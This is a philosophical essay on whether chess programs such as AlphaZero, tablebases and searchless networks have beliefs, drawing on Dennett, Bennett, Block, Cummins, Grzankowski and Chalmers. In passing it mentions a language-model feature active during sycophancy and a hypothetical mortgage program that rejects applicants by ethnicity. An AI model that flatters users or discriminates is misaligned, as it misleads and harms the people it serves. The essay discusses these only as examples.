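John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) considers at length a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the Battle of Waterloo, and he thinks we need not say that it understands the concept of "too cold". The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. Searle had once asked McCarthy what beliefs McCarthy's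 own thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the same three.

McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he had rules for judging such ascriptions. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and should come from observation or inference, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so we should ascribe none to a stone. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs. McCarthy remarked that it is hard to ascribe them to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

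McCarthy also found the vocabulary useful. When his house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck, an explanation he could state in the same terms as his first two guesses. He adds that the three beliefs stay the same across all possible thermostats, while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he says that calling a thermostat intentional is like admitting 1 or 2 to the number system.

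An engineer, though, doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, which suggests that people do so only out of ignorance. Dennett answers with a thought experiment that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians understand human beings as thoroughly as engineers understand thermostats. The Martians can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, without ascribing a belief to anyone. Dennett argues that they would still fail to see that many other movements, by the stockbroker or by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The Martians' physics doesn't group those movements together.

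This defends stockbrokers better than it defends thermostats, since a thermostat has only one way of ordering heat.

### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) argues that we should explain a system's behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they group together episodes that no single mechanical description groups. He calls this the unity condition. Dennett had made the same observation about grouping, but Bennett wants it to be a requirement. This is his answer to the question of why anyone should explain behaviour by beliefs when chemistry offers a deeper and more precise explanation. Bennett thinks Dennett sometimes writes as if the reason were that we often don't know the chemistry, or as if we needed no reason because we can look at things however we like. He thinks this is how thermostats come to count as having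 beliefs.

His example is an animal that may or may not be seeking food. Suppose that whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so nothing supports the claim that it wants food. Now suppose that it gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations in which it acts may have nothing in common except that the animal can do something in them to get food, and its movements may share only a tendency to get it. If nobody can describe either group without mentioning food, an observer is entitled to say that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some.

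Animals make mistakes, so Bennett broadens the description. A situation belongs to the group if, to the animal's senses, it resembles situations in which food was available. An animal that snaps at a fly-sized scrap of bark gets no food, but the same movement would usually have caught a fly.

A thermostat fails Bennett's condition because one mechanical rule, "Whenever the sensor registers less than 19 degrees, the switch closes", covers every occasion on which it turns on the heat. McCarthy observed that thermostats with different mechanisms can have the same beliefs, but the condition is about grouping the different acts of a single thermostat.

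AlphaZero passes this test easily, at least for simple ascriptions. When its opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, AlphaZero may capture the attacking piece, block its path, open an escape square for the king, or give check first. The positions needn't share any arrangement of pieces, and the replies needn't share a piece, a direction or a distance, but each position contains a threat and each reply meets it. The mechanical description that AlphaZero plays the move its search has visited most covers all these replies, but it also covers all its other moves, so it doesn't pick out the defensive ones.

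The unity condition also helps an observer decide what to ascribe. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives a warning cry wants its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or only wants them to climb a tree. To justify the richer answer, an observer needs some cases in which the cry doesn't tend to send them up trees but still tends to make them act as if there were a leopard. The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero's supposed belief that an attack is worth a pawn. To rule out the possibility that it merely likes open lines near the enemy king, an observer would need positions in which it gives up a pawn for an attack that opens no lines, and others in which the lines are open but no attack is possible, and it keeps the pawn.

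Bennett allows that unity is a matter of degree, though he adds that some things don't belong on the scale at all. Dennett could have adopted Bennett's condition while changing little in his own view, since it concerns behaviour and doesn't require anyone to find a belief inside the system. But he wanted to keep the thermostat on the scale because he thought it helped to explain how a system's states come to be about anything.

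### What AlphaZero's beliefs could be about

Dennett's thermostat can have about half a dozen beliefs, but he doubts that any of them concerns heat. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different inputs and outputs. Strictly, we can attribute to it only the beliefs that something is too much one way or the other and that it should respond in a certain way.

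Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else without rebuilding it, until nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work. At that stage Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He finds no "magic moment" at which it becomes a real believer.

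By this measure AlphaZero is a mixed case. A network trained on chess is useless for nearly everything else, including controlling a boiler or playing Go. But its only links to the world are the grids of numbers it receives and the move it outputs, so it would work equally well for any game with the same structure.

Noughts and crosses is a small example. Two players take turns claiming squares, and the first to get three in a line wins. In another game, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are the same, because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and these eight lines are the only ways to make 15 from three of the numbers. A network trained on one game can play the other once somebody relabels its inputs and outputs. Nothing in its play or parameters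 settles whether it believes that a line is open or that a sum is within reach.

AlphaZero's states are less open to reinterpretation than the thermostat's, because whatever they are about must have a structure as intricate as that of chess. The reinterpretations that remain may be harmless, because people who use bottle tops for missing pawns are still playing chess, and a game with exactly the structure of chess is arguably chess with unusual pieces.

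The philosopher Holger Lyre makes a similar point about Go in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019). He distinguishes the meaning something has through its role in a system of rules from the meaning it has by referring to something in the world. The word "tree" refers to trees, which the rules of grammar don't determine. A chess knight or a Go stone refers to nothing and has only its role in the game. A system that has mastered those roles therefore seems to have everything it needs for meaning within the game, and Lyre thinks AlphaGo has got this far.

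Lyre then considers Ludwig Wittgenstein's stricter standard, that rules exist only where there is a public practice of following them. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates an exact copy of part of England that lasts two minutes, in which someone does what an English mathematician does when calculating. On Lyre's reading, this person isn't calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him. AlphaGo takes no part in the shared practice of Go, so by the same standard it doesn't play Go. Lyre calls Wittgenstein's reflections radical and sets these doubts aside for practical purposes.

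AlphaGo may meet even this standard. It played Lee Sedol in public under match rules, and professionals later studied and copied its moves, whereas the two-minute mathematician has no colleagues who could correct him or learn from him.

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), adopt Dennett's test and conclude that AlphaZero wants to get the pieces on the board into a winning position but doesn't want to win chess matches. If it did, and had suitable beliefs, it would try to persuade people to play against it. Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit that wants to satisfy its hunger and believes there is salad nearby acquires a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire can produce only further desires about the board, such as a desire to move a certain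 pawn one square.

The conclusion seems right, but the fact that AlphaZero doesn't invite opponents to play is weak evidence for it. AlphaZero can only output moves, and a prisoner with only a chessboard wouldn't recruit opponents either. AlphaZero's inputs are better evidence. A human player who needs only a draw to win a match will often steer towards one. AlphaZero has no input indicating that a draw is enough, so anyone who ascribes to it a desire to win the match will wrongly expect it to play cautiously in that situation.

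Jebari and Lundborg narrow the thermostat's desires even further. If it wanted a comfortable room, they reason, it would be stupid not to close the blinds when the sun came in. So they credit it only with a desire to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a threshold. Here the word "desire" adds nothing, because the ascription merely repeats the instruction, and Bennett's condition would exclude it.

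### Learning from outcomes

Another way to exclude thermostats is to consider how they came to behave as they do. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must have learned its response to some feature of its environment. A thermostat's makers built its response in, so on this theory it isn't an agent. But Butlin finds the theory too broad, because it counts AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, as an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when shown a panda, yet it isn't pursuing any goal.

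Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn to produce outputs because of what they lead to, such as a state from which it can get a reward later. AlexNet can't do this, since its labels don't affect which picture comes next. AlphaZero can, because its moves help determine which positions it reaches, and the results of its games are used to adjust the network that guided those moves. On Butlin's account, such a system is still an agent after its training stops, because its outputs still result from that learning.

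Butlin holds that planning with a model that a programmer supplied isn't enough for agency, because it involves no learning. A traditional chess program with a hand-written evaluation would therefore fail his test, however far ahead it looked. Butlin is writing about agency and goals and doesn't offer a theory of belief, but he still differs from Dennett, because on his view Dennett's original chess computer would have no goals.

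Dennett had asked Dretske why the response has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin replies that without this requirement plants and simple artefacts would count as agents, and that an agent should be somewhat independent of what its designers knew. The first reason won't persuade Dennett, who was content to count them. The second is better, but it favours learning only where learning provides that independence.

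### Block's list of conversations

Thermostats behave too simply for their beliefs to matter much. A lookup table's behavior can be arbitrarily impressive, even though it only finds an entry and returns it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that there must be more to intelligence than behaviour. He imagines a team of programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. The list is finite because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the person replies, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine "has the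 intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He rules out only some ways of producing it and doesn't require machines to work like people. He thinks it would be chauvinist to deny intelligence to Martians because they process information differently. He excludes the stored list because any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Any intelligence in machines that people equip to learn and solve problems would belong to the machines.

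One of Block's examples comes from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. The two games are identical, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two without knowing anything about chess beyond how to copy a move.

Block directs his argument at a definition of intelligence, but a list that behaves like a believer is just as much a problem for Dennett's definition of belief. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski has since used the argument against modern AI systems.

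### Tablebases

Chess has real machines of this kind, called tablebases. A tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with few enough pieces. A program builds one by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

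As of 2026, complete chess endgame tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and partial tables exist for eight. The seven-piece tables hold about 424 trillion positions. In Syzygy, the most widely used format, they take up about 18 terabytes, or a third of a bit per position. A program that plays from them always wins a won position and never loses a drawn one. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves if players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and even grandmasters can't explain most of those moves.

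An observer who has never heard of tablebases can say that such a program forces a win whenever there is one, and will always be right. That short description, together with the rules of chess, determines the results of all 424 trillion positions, and few descriptions compress their data so well. Yet the program does no planning when it chooses a move, and only looks up the entries for the positions it could move to and picks the best.

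The sentence is less useful for predicting individual moves. Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a1, and Black has only a king, on h8. White has 20 legal moves. Rook to a8 gives checkmate, but the other 19 all keep the win, so a desire to keep the win rules out none of them. A program with no other desire could move its rook back and forth indefinitely. If the observer adds a desire to win quickly, the ascription predicts the move exactly and saves log₂(20) = 4.32 bits.

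Because of the fifty-move rule, Syzygy tables record how soon the winning side can force a capture or a pawn move, so a program that follows them may take a pawn when it could have given mate in three. Observers who notice this can revise the goal they attribute to the program in the usual way, from mating soon to making irreversible progress soon.

Bennett's unity condition doesn't exclude the tablebase. The positions it wins may have nothing in common except that each contains a winning move, just as AlphaZero's defensive moves had nothing in common except that each answered a threat. The rule that it plays whatever the table recommends doesn't single out the wins, because it also covers draws and losses. So the tablebase raises a different problem from the thermostat. Its behaviour has the unity Bennett requires, and the only reason for suspicion is how it produces that behaviour.

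### Should the table count?

Dennett's most consistent reply is to accept that the tablebase program believes certain positions are won and wants to win them, though it believes little else. Its table has no entries for positions with an eighth piece, and much of the table would be wrong if pawns could no longer promote to queens. A program that searches would only need the new rule typed in. The tablebase program would sit somewhat above the thermostat on Dennett's scale and well below AlphaZero.

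Someone without the lookup table can predict the program's moves only by working out what a player who wanted to win would do. Ascribing beliefs and desires to the program therefore helps that person, whereas everyone can foresee what a lectern will do without ascribing any to it. The complaint about the lectern, that the ascription tells us nothing new, applies to the program only for people who can read its moves from the table. Dennett also held that whether a system has beliefs doesn't depend on who is watching, so their quicker method doesn't matter.

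Others reply that Block's machine is impossible and therefore shows nothing about real ones. Chess illustrates how large such a machine would have to be. Syzygy tables take about 1 gigabyte for five pieces, 150 for six and 18,000 for seven, so each extra piece has multiplied the size by more than a hundred. John Tromp, a computer scientist, has estimated that chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At a third of a bit each, a complete table would take about 2 × 10³¹ terabytes. Dennett describes the same difficulty in designing minds, where asking a system to handle ten per cent more tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, a problem the brain has somehow got round.

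Strong play across the whole of chess is therefore excellent evidence that something other than a list produces it. That supports the case for AlphaZero having beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether the seven-piece table has them, because that table exists. Anyone who says that a complete table would lack beliefs, if one could be built, also accepts most of Block's point, since they have agreed that what goes on inside matters.

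Block's remark about the programmers suggests a third reply, which is to credit whatever produced the table. This is easy in his story, where a person thought of every answer, but nobody thought of the moves in a 500-move win. The generating program computed them by applying the same two steps to every position, without the goal of winning any particular one, and the people who wrote those steps didn't know what moves would result. Butlin would exclude the generating program too, because working backwards from checkmate relies on rules that a programmer supplied and involves no learning.

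The reply looks better in terms of description length. A program that generates the tables is tiny compared with 18 terabytes of results, so the shortest description of the tables' play is roughly that program, which consists of the rules of chess and a procedure for finding moves that win against any defence. "It wants to win and never makes a mistake" is nearly the same description in everyday words. On this reading, the belief talk is accurate, but it describes the program, whose results the tables store.

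The remaining demand is for the right kind of inner process, and Block admits that he can't say much about what that is. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, without needing a better definition to offer. This is reasonable for a counterexample, but it gives little guidance about programs that fall between a list and a planner.

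Lyre thinks the objection fits Deep Blue, which he describes as calculating a look-up tree with built-in expertise, but is much less plausible for AlphaGo, which taught itself. His description of Deep Blue seems wrong, because the program didn't look up most of its moves. It generated over 100 million positions a second during play, few of which anyone had ever stored. AlphaGo also searches by generating positions, though far fewer of them, so looking ahead doesn't distinguish the two programs. AlphaGo has the advantage if learning is what matters, but then a program could qualify without looking ahead at all.

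### Networks that play without search

Programs of that kind now exist. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, producing about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. The program uses the network to score each legal move once, then plays the move with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Later that year, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched its strength with a network that needed about a thirtieth of the computation.

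At 16 bits per parameter, the network takes up 4.3 billion bits, or just under 0.3 bits for each estimate in its training data. It could still be a kind of table at that size, because the seven-piece tablebase stores its results almost as compactly. But unlike a tablebase, which has no entry for a position outside its range, the network plays well in positions that were not in its training data. It needs this ability because most games move beyond familiar positions after the opening.

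The network got its judgement from Stockfish, much as Jones got his moves from the grandmasters, but Jones needs a grandmaster to supply every move. The network has to evaluate positions Stockfish never scored without its help, so whatever it learned from Stockfish must be more general than a list of answers.

Butlin's theory implies that Ruoss's network isn't an agent. He denies that a system is an agent if it learns to mimic one from examples labelled with the right output, because its training responds only to whether each output matches its label, not to what the output leads to. Ruoss's network learned this way. AlphaZero's network learned from the results of its own games, so it could count as part of an agent even with the search switched off. If the two networks chose the same move in every position, Butlin would still say that only AlphaZero's had goals, because of how it learned.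 Dennett would have to treat them alike, since the same ascriptions would predict both equally well.

The actual network's play does show how it was trained. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to make progress when it was winning easily. If several moves all have a winning chance of nearly 100 per cent, the scores give no basis for choosing the one that makes progress. A program whose only goal is to keep the win with its king and rook has the same problem. The team worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. The network also receives the current position but no earlier ones, so it can't tell when it is about to allow a draw by repetition.

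An observer who assumes that the program wants to win and knows the game so far will get these cases wrong. A more accurate description is that it prefers moves Stockfish would rate as likely to win, and doesn't know what has already happened. This goal is narrower than AlphaZero's, and the evidence for it comes entirely from the network's play. It is harder to tell from outside whether the network plans. A single pass through many layers could include some lookahead, and researchers have found signs of this in one of Leela Chess Zero's networks, so a program without a search algorithm may still have a network that searches a little.

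## Whether a belief needs a matching state inside the program

The designer of a chess program once complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to an opponent, who can attack an early queen with less valuable pieces and chase it around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none stated that the queen should come out early. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) used the example against Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are sentences stored in the head.

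### Fodor's inner sentences

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that to believe that snow is white is to have an inner sentence with that meaning and to use it in the way that makes it a belief. In one of his arguments, an agent decides what to do by working out what would probably follow from each available action, ranking the results and acting on the ranking. To do this, it must represent the possible actions. Since there is no limit to how complicated an action can be, the agent needs a system that can build endlessly many representations from a stock of parts, as a language does.

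Dennett found it hard to believe that a chicken or a fish represents options of unlimited complexity, when a few dozen would cover most of what it does. AlphaZero doesn't need such options either. Its search represents possible moves and evaluates their results, much as Fodor's account requires. But chess has a fixed set of moves, so the network can have one output for each and doesn't need to build them up like sentences.

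A further difficulty is that people have far more beliefs than they have ever thought about. In Dennett's example, everyone believes that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, but it is hard to accept that anyone formed that sentence in childhood, even unconsciously. Chess players also believe that a bishop can't capture three pieces in one move. A defender of Fodor could say that people store a few general facts and would derive the rest if asked. But then having one of the derived beliefs consists partly in what a person would do in certain circumstances, and Fodor had dismissed accounts of that kind.

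Dennett also imagines that researchers discover every computational process in a woman called Mary and build a robot, Ruth, that copies them. If Mary believes something, so does Ruth. They then give another robot, Sally, a program that is equivalent to Ruth's but computes in a different way. Mary's beliefs predict Sally's actions just as well, so Dennett says that Sally has them too. Sally may respond more slowly or make different slips, but he doesn't think belief ascriptions are supposed to predict those. (With a chess clock running, this is harder to maintain, since a slower player can lose on time.)

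Dennett thinks Fodor confused the question of what causes someone's behaviour with the question of what makes it true that they believe something. Suppose a man thinks his bank statement records actual money moving between labelled boxes, and invents "anti-dollars" to explain his overdraft. There is a true story about how the bank's machinery works, but the machinery isn't what makes the account overdrawn. Similarly, Dennett thinks that answering the first question doesn't yet answer the second.

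The queen program seems to have the belief without containing a sentence that expresses it. Fodor's defenders can reply that the designer was only describing a flaw colourfully. To judge that reply, it helps to know what could produce the habit other than a stored goal.

### How a program can have information it never states

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that it is common and useful to describe programs by information they don't explicitly represent. But he objects that Dennett encourages such descriptions without asking how they relate to what the program does represent.

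Cummins first sets aside a version of the story that he finds boring, in which the program does have a matching state. The programmer may have written nothing about queens but included a rule that, in certain circumstances, makes the program adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the running program builds the goal "deploy the queen". Cummins assumes that no such state ever arises, and distinguishes three other ways the information could be present.

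A program may hold information in the order in which it does things. Cummins calls this control-implicit information. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might test the capacitors only after checking that the power supply works. Whenever it is testing capacitors, it has the information that the power is fine, though this isn't recorded in its memory. A chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. This should delay moving the queen, but if the program scores moves partly by how aggressive they are, few opening moves by the lesser pieces will score well enough, and it will turn to the queen too soon.

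Domain-implicit information lies partly in the program's surroundings. Directions made up only of left turns, right turns and a parked car can lead someone to Cummins's house without giving its address, which nobody can work out from them without using a map or walking the route. In the chess example, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit these until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

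The program may also execute a rule without representing it. Suppose the programmer wrote the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer believed this was good chess, but Cummins denies that the program does. The program simply carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The instruction may be stored in a file, but the software that runs the chess program reads that file, and the chess program itself does not.

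Cummins does allow that the program represents the position on the board. For knowledge or belief, he requires at least that a representation exist in the running system, that it be available as a premise in reasoning, and that it be open to correction by evidence. AlphaZero's evaluations of particular moves come close to meeting these conditions. During a search, it builds an average evaluation of each move, uses it to decide where to search next, and revises it on reaching new positions, though it uses the average in a formula, not as a premise in an argument. A general preference for early queen moves would be spread through the network's parameters. Training adjusts these in response to results, but the search only runs the network and can't reason about its parameters. So AlphaZero might believe that a particular queen move is good without believing that queens should come out early.

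Whether a program has a belief can also affect how it plays. At the start of a game, White's queen can't move because other pieces surround it. A program that used "my queen should come out early" as a premise would advance a pawn to open a path, while one that only executed an instruction to bring the queen out early might wait until some other plan happened to free it. If a program with the belief can learn, it should also give the belief up after losing enough games by bringing its queen out early. Dennett could therefore cite a crude program's play as grounds for denying that it has the belief, without requiring an inner representation.

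### Two patterns that need separate evidence

Dennett distinguishes the claim that belief talk picks out a pattern in behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern inside produces it. The queen program has the pattern in behaviour but not the one inside. For the second claim to hold, each ascribed belief would need its own inner state, with parts that correspond to the words of the sentence expressing the belief, and physical causes would have to follow the same steps as the reasoning. Predicting a program's moves tests the first claim, but testing the second requires looking inside the program.

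Dennett took the inner pattern seriously in people because a brain has a limited number of cells yet copes with an almost unlimited range of new situations, so it must use some compact system that can be extended indefinitely. Human language was the only known model of such a system, and he summed up the argument as "what else could it be?" He thought this justified investigating the hypothesis but not assuming it was true. AlphaZero is now another candidate, at least for chess. It handles positions that are new to it, and nobody gave it a sentence-like code, though self-play could conceivably have produced one.

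If nothing inside a program matches the pattern in its behaviour, something else must explain why the behaviour is so orderly. In 1991, Dennett suggested that selection could explain it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, because selection favoured wings that worked. Similarly, a system that improves its own design can come to follow a sensible rule of thought without representing it. Self-play could lead a chess network to follow such a rule.

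Dennett argues that a belief can be a cause even if it has no state of its own. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changes in its meaning affect the crowd more than changes in its colour do. He thinks that finding such a pattern is already finding a cause, since varying what people believe varies what they do. This argument supports using beliefs to pick out causes, but it doesn't explain how the causation works in any particular head.

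A program's internal structure still matters. For Dennett, a state counts as a representation through its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. Only some structures can play such roles, so his test indirectly limits what a believer can be made of. Dennett remarks that a brain as uniform as jelly couldn't think. He also distinguishes what a signal means to the system that receives it from what an outsider can read into it. A probe that detects king safety in a network's activity shows only that an outsider can read it there. On Dennett's view, the activity represents king safety only if the rest of the network uses that activity.

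### The case for looking inside

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), Alex Grzankowski, a philosopher at the University of London, argues that a system's behaviour can't by itself settle whether it understands or only mimics understanding. The paper criticises Microsoft researchers who gave the language model GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Such tests tell us something about children partly because children's brains are like those of adults, but a language model has no such similarity to support the inference.

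One of Grzankowski's examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to cues from the people around him. This shows that how a task gets done matters, but it isn't much of a problem for Dennett. As Grzankowski acknowledges, experimenters exposed Hans by checking whether he could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. He couldn't, so attributing to him the belief that seven times two is fourteen no longer predicted his taps.

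Grzankowski also uses an example from GPT-2 Small, a small language model. Researchers gave the model a sentence that starts with John and Mary going to the shops and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It correctly supplied "Mary". They then found components in the model that pick out the names in the sentence, drop any that occur twice and output the one that is left. Grzankowski thinks a competent speaker would instead rely on something like the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. He concludes that the model is matching patterns and that this isn't linguistic competence.

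Here too, further behaviour could reveal the difference. In "John and Mary went to the shops. Mary had paid, so John gave the money to", both names occur twice, so a system that relied only on the rule would have no name left, while a person would still say "Mary". Knowing the mechanism helps an experimenter think of this test, which someone who had seen only the model's successes might never think to try.

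Grzankowski takes his positive account of representation from Fred Dretske. On this account, an inner state represents a feature of the world if it reliably accompanies that feature and the system comes to use it to trigger an action because it does so. An engineer chose the metal strip in a thermostat for this role, but training can select the state in a learned system, so its meaning doesn't depend on a designer's intentions. A state in AlphaZero that reliably accompanied exposed kings would represent them if self-play had led the program to use that state to trigger moves because of the correlation. Dennett and Dretske agree that correlation alone isn't enough, but Dretske also requires the right history, and he doesn't need to establish first that the whole system is predictable from the intentional stance.

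In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme to find such states. Researchers would work out a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions from its structure, parameters, activity and surroundings, aiming to record them in a "thought log" as they change. His sample log, from chess, lists the goal of winning, a judgement held with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

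AlphaZero's search already supplies something like a log of the program's attitudes, because it keeps an evaluation of each move it considers. It doesn't supply the reasons for those evaluations, such as that a move keeps an attack going. A log also couldn't list every belief, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes every statement of the form "that or something else". Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes, which would rarely include the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats. He also says that a system can have such attitudes without a language of thought, so the absence of inner sentences in AlphaZero wouldn't rule them out.

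Chalmers groups Dennett's approach with those of Donald Davidson and W. V. Quine as broadly behaviourist, and says that these approaches have gradually fallen out of favour. He objects that in interpretationist theories, a state's meaning depends mainly on how the system uses it, which often leaves several meanings possible. Theories that base meaning on the information a state carries work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition. Many philosophers therefore combine the two. On a combined view, a state that represented an exposed king would both respond to exposed kings and lead to moves that exploit them.

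Chalmers acknowledges that present methods have limits. To train a probe, researchers must already know the right answer for each example, which is easy for the position of a piece and hard for a goal. Some of the features they find aren't beliefs or even concepts. Researchers identified a feature in one language model that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a feature that became active whenever a chess network was about to bring its queen out early might only mark the habit, as Cummins would expect.

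Someone who examines the internal workings of a chess program may be trying to choose between two interpretations of its play, to find out whether it has beliefs at all, or to predict what it will do in new positions. A finding that helps with one of these aims can be useless for another.

### Choosing between readings of the same play

Grzankowski imagines two mortgage programs that both reject every Hispanic applicant. One represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide. The other responds to some bizarre, irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic. Their decisions are identical, so only looking inside shows which program is discriminating by ethnicity. Likewise, a record of AlphaZero's sacrifices in chess might fit both the reading that it values attacks and the reading that it values open lines near the enemy king.

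Internal evidence would favour the attack reading if researchers found separate states for attacks and open lines, changed each without changing the other, and saw that the sacrifices depended on the state for attacks. The evidence would be weak if changing either state made no difference, or if the same activity could be decoded equally well as either property. Grzankowski is optimistic that careful experiments can reduce such ambiguities. He mentions work on a network trained on the board game Othello, which seems to record pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

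Dennett can accept this evidence whenever the two readings disagree about some possible position. The inner states then indicate what the program would do in that position, and he already counts such dispositions toward what it believes. If the readings agree about every possible position, he would say that the researchers had learned about the program's method, not its beliefs. Dennett notes that one person may divide 67 by 12 by long division and another by subtracting 12 repeatedly. Timings and typical errors can show which method each uses, but both come to believe that the answer is 5 with 7 left over. Chalmers wants a better theory of content to remove as many of these ambiguities as possible, whereas Dennett is willing to leave some of them permanently unsettled.

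### A further condition for belief

Cummins holds the stricter view that having the right inner representation is part of what it takes to believe something. On his view, a program without that representation doesn't have the belief, however well we can predict its behaviour by ascribing the belief to it. People who deny that Block's lookup table is intelligent similarly require that behaviour be produced in the right way.

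Two systems that behave alike would support the demand for a matching internal state if we had a good reason, apart from intuition, to say that only one of them has the belief. The best reason is that a belief should combine with others to yield new conclusions, which an isolated instruction can't do. But this difference normally shows in behaviour, as when a program fails to clear a path for its queen. If it never showed, the two systems would be like Ruth and Sally, and it is hard to say what Sally would be missing.

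The human case also counts against requiring a matching internal state for each belief. If neuroscientists discovered that brains have no separate state for each belief, most people would probably decide that Fodor was wrong about what beliefs are, and few would conclude that nobody had ever believed anything.

Experiments alone can't settle whether a belief needs a matching state inside the program. If researchers found a distinct state in AlphaZero for every belief that commentators ascribe to it, they would confirm that AlphaZero has matching internal states as well as a pattern in its play. They wouldn't show that a program without such states lacks beliefs. Dennett can welcome the discovery, but he can't accept that beliefs require matching states without giving up his definition of belief. Chalmers suspects that disputes of this sort are partly verbal, because there are several notions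 close to "belief". He proposes that researchers who want to avoid these disputes work with a broader class of attitudes, which even a thermostat can have.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar positions

Suppose an observer has seen the queen program play only strong opponents, and its queen has come out early every time. Four explanations fit. The program may build the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece, run out of acceptable moves by lesser pieces, fall victim to its own poor tactics, or execute an instruction about the queen. They predict different things elsewhere:

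- Against a weak opponent who leaves its knights alone, the program with poor tactics will keep its queen at home.
- In an opening where a knight can attack at once, the program that considers lesser pieces first will move the knight.
- In a game that starts without queens, the program that deploys its highest-rated piece will hurry a rook out, while the one with the instruction will show no such haste.

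Someone who has read the code can make these forecasts before the first unusual game, but the advantage is limited. An observer who starts with the four explanations equally likely, and reweights them by how well they predict, will need at most log₂(4) = 2 more bits in total to record the moves than someone who has read the code, however many games follow. With a million candidate explanations, the difference would still be at most about 20 bits. Reading the code helps more when nobody watching the games has thought of the true explanation, because reweighting the existing candidates cannot find it.

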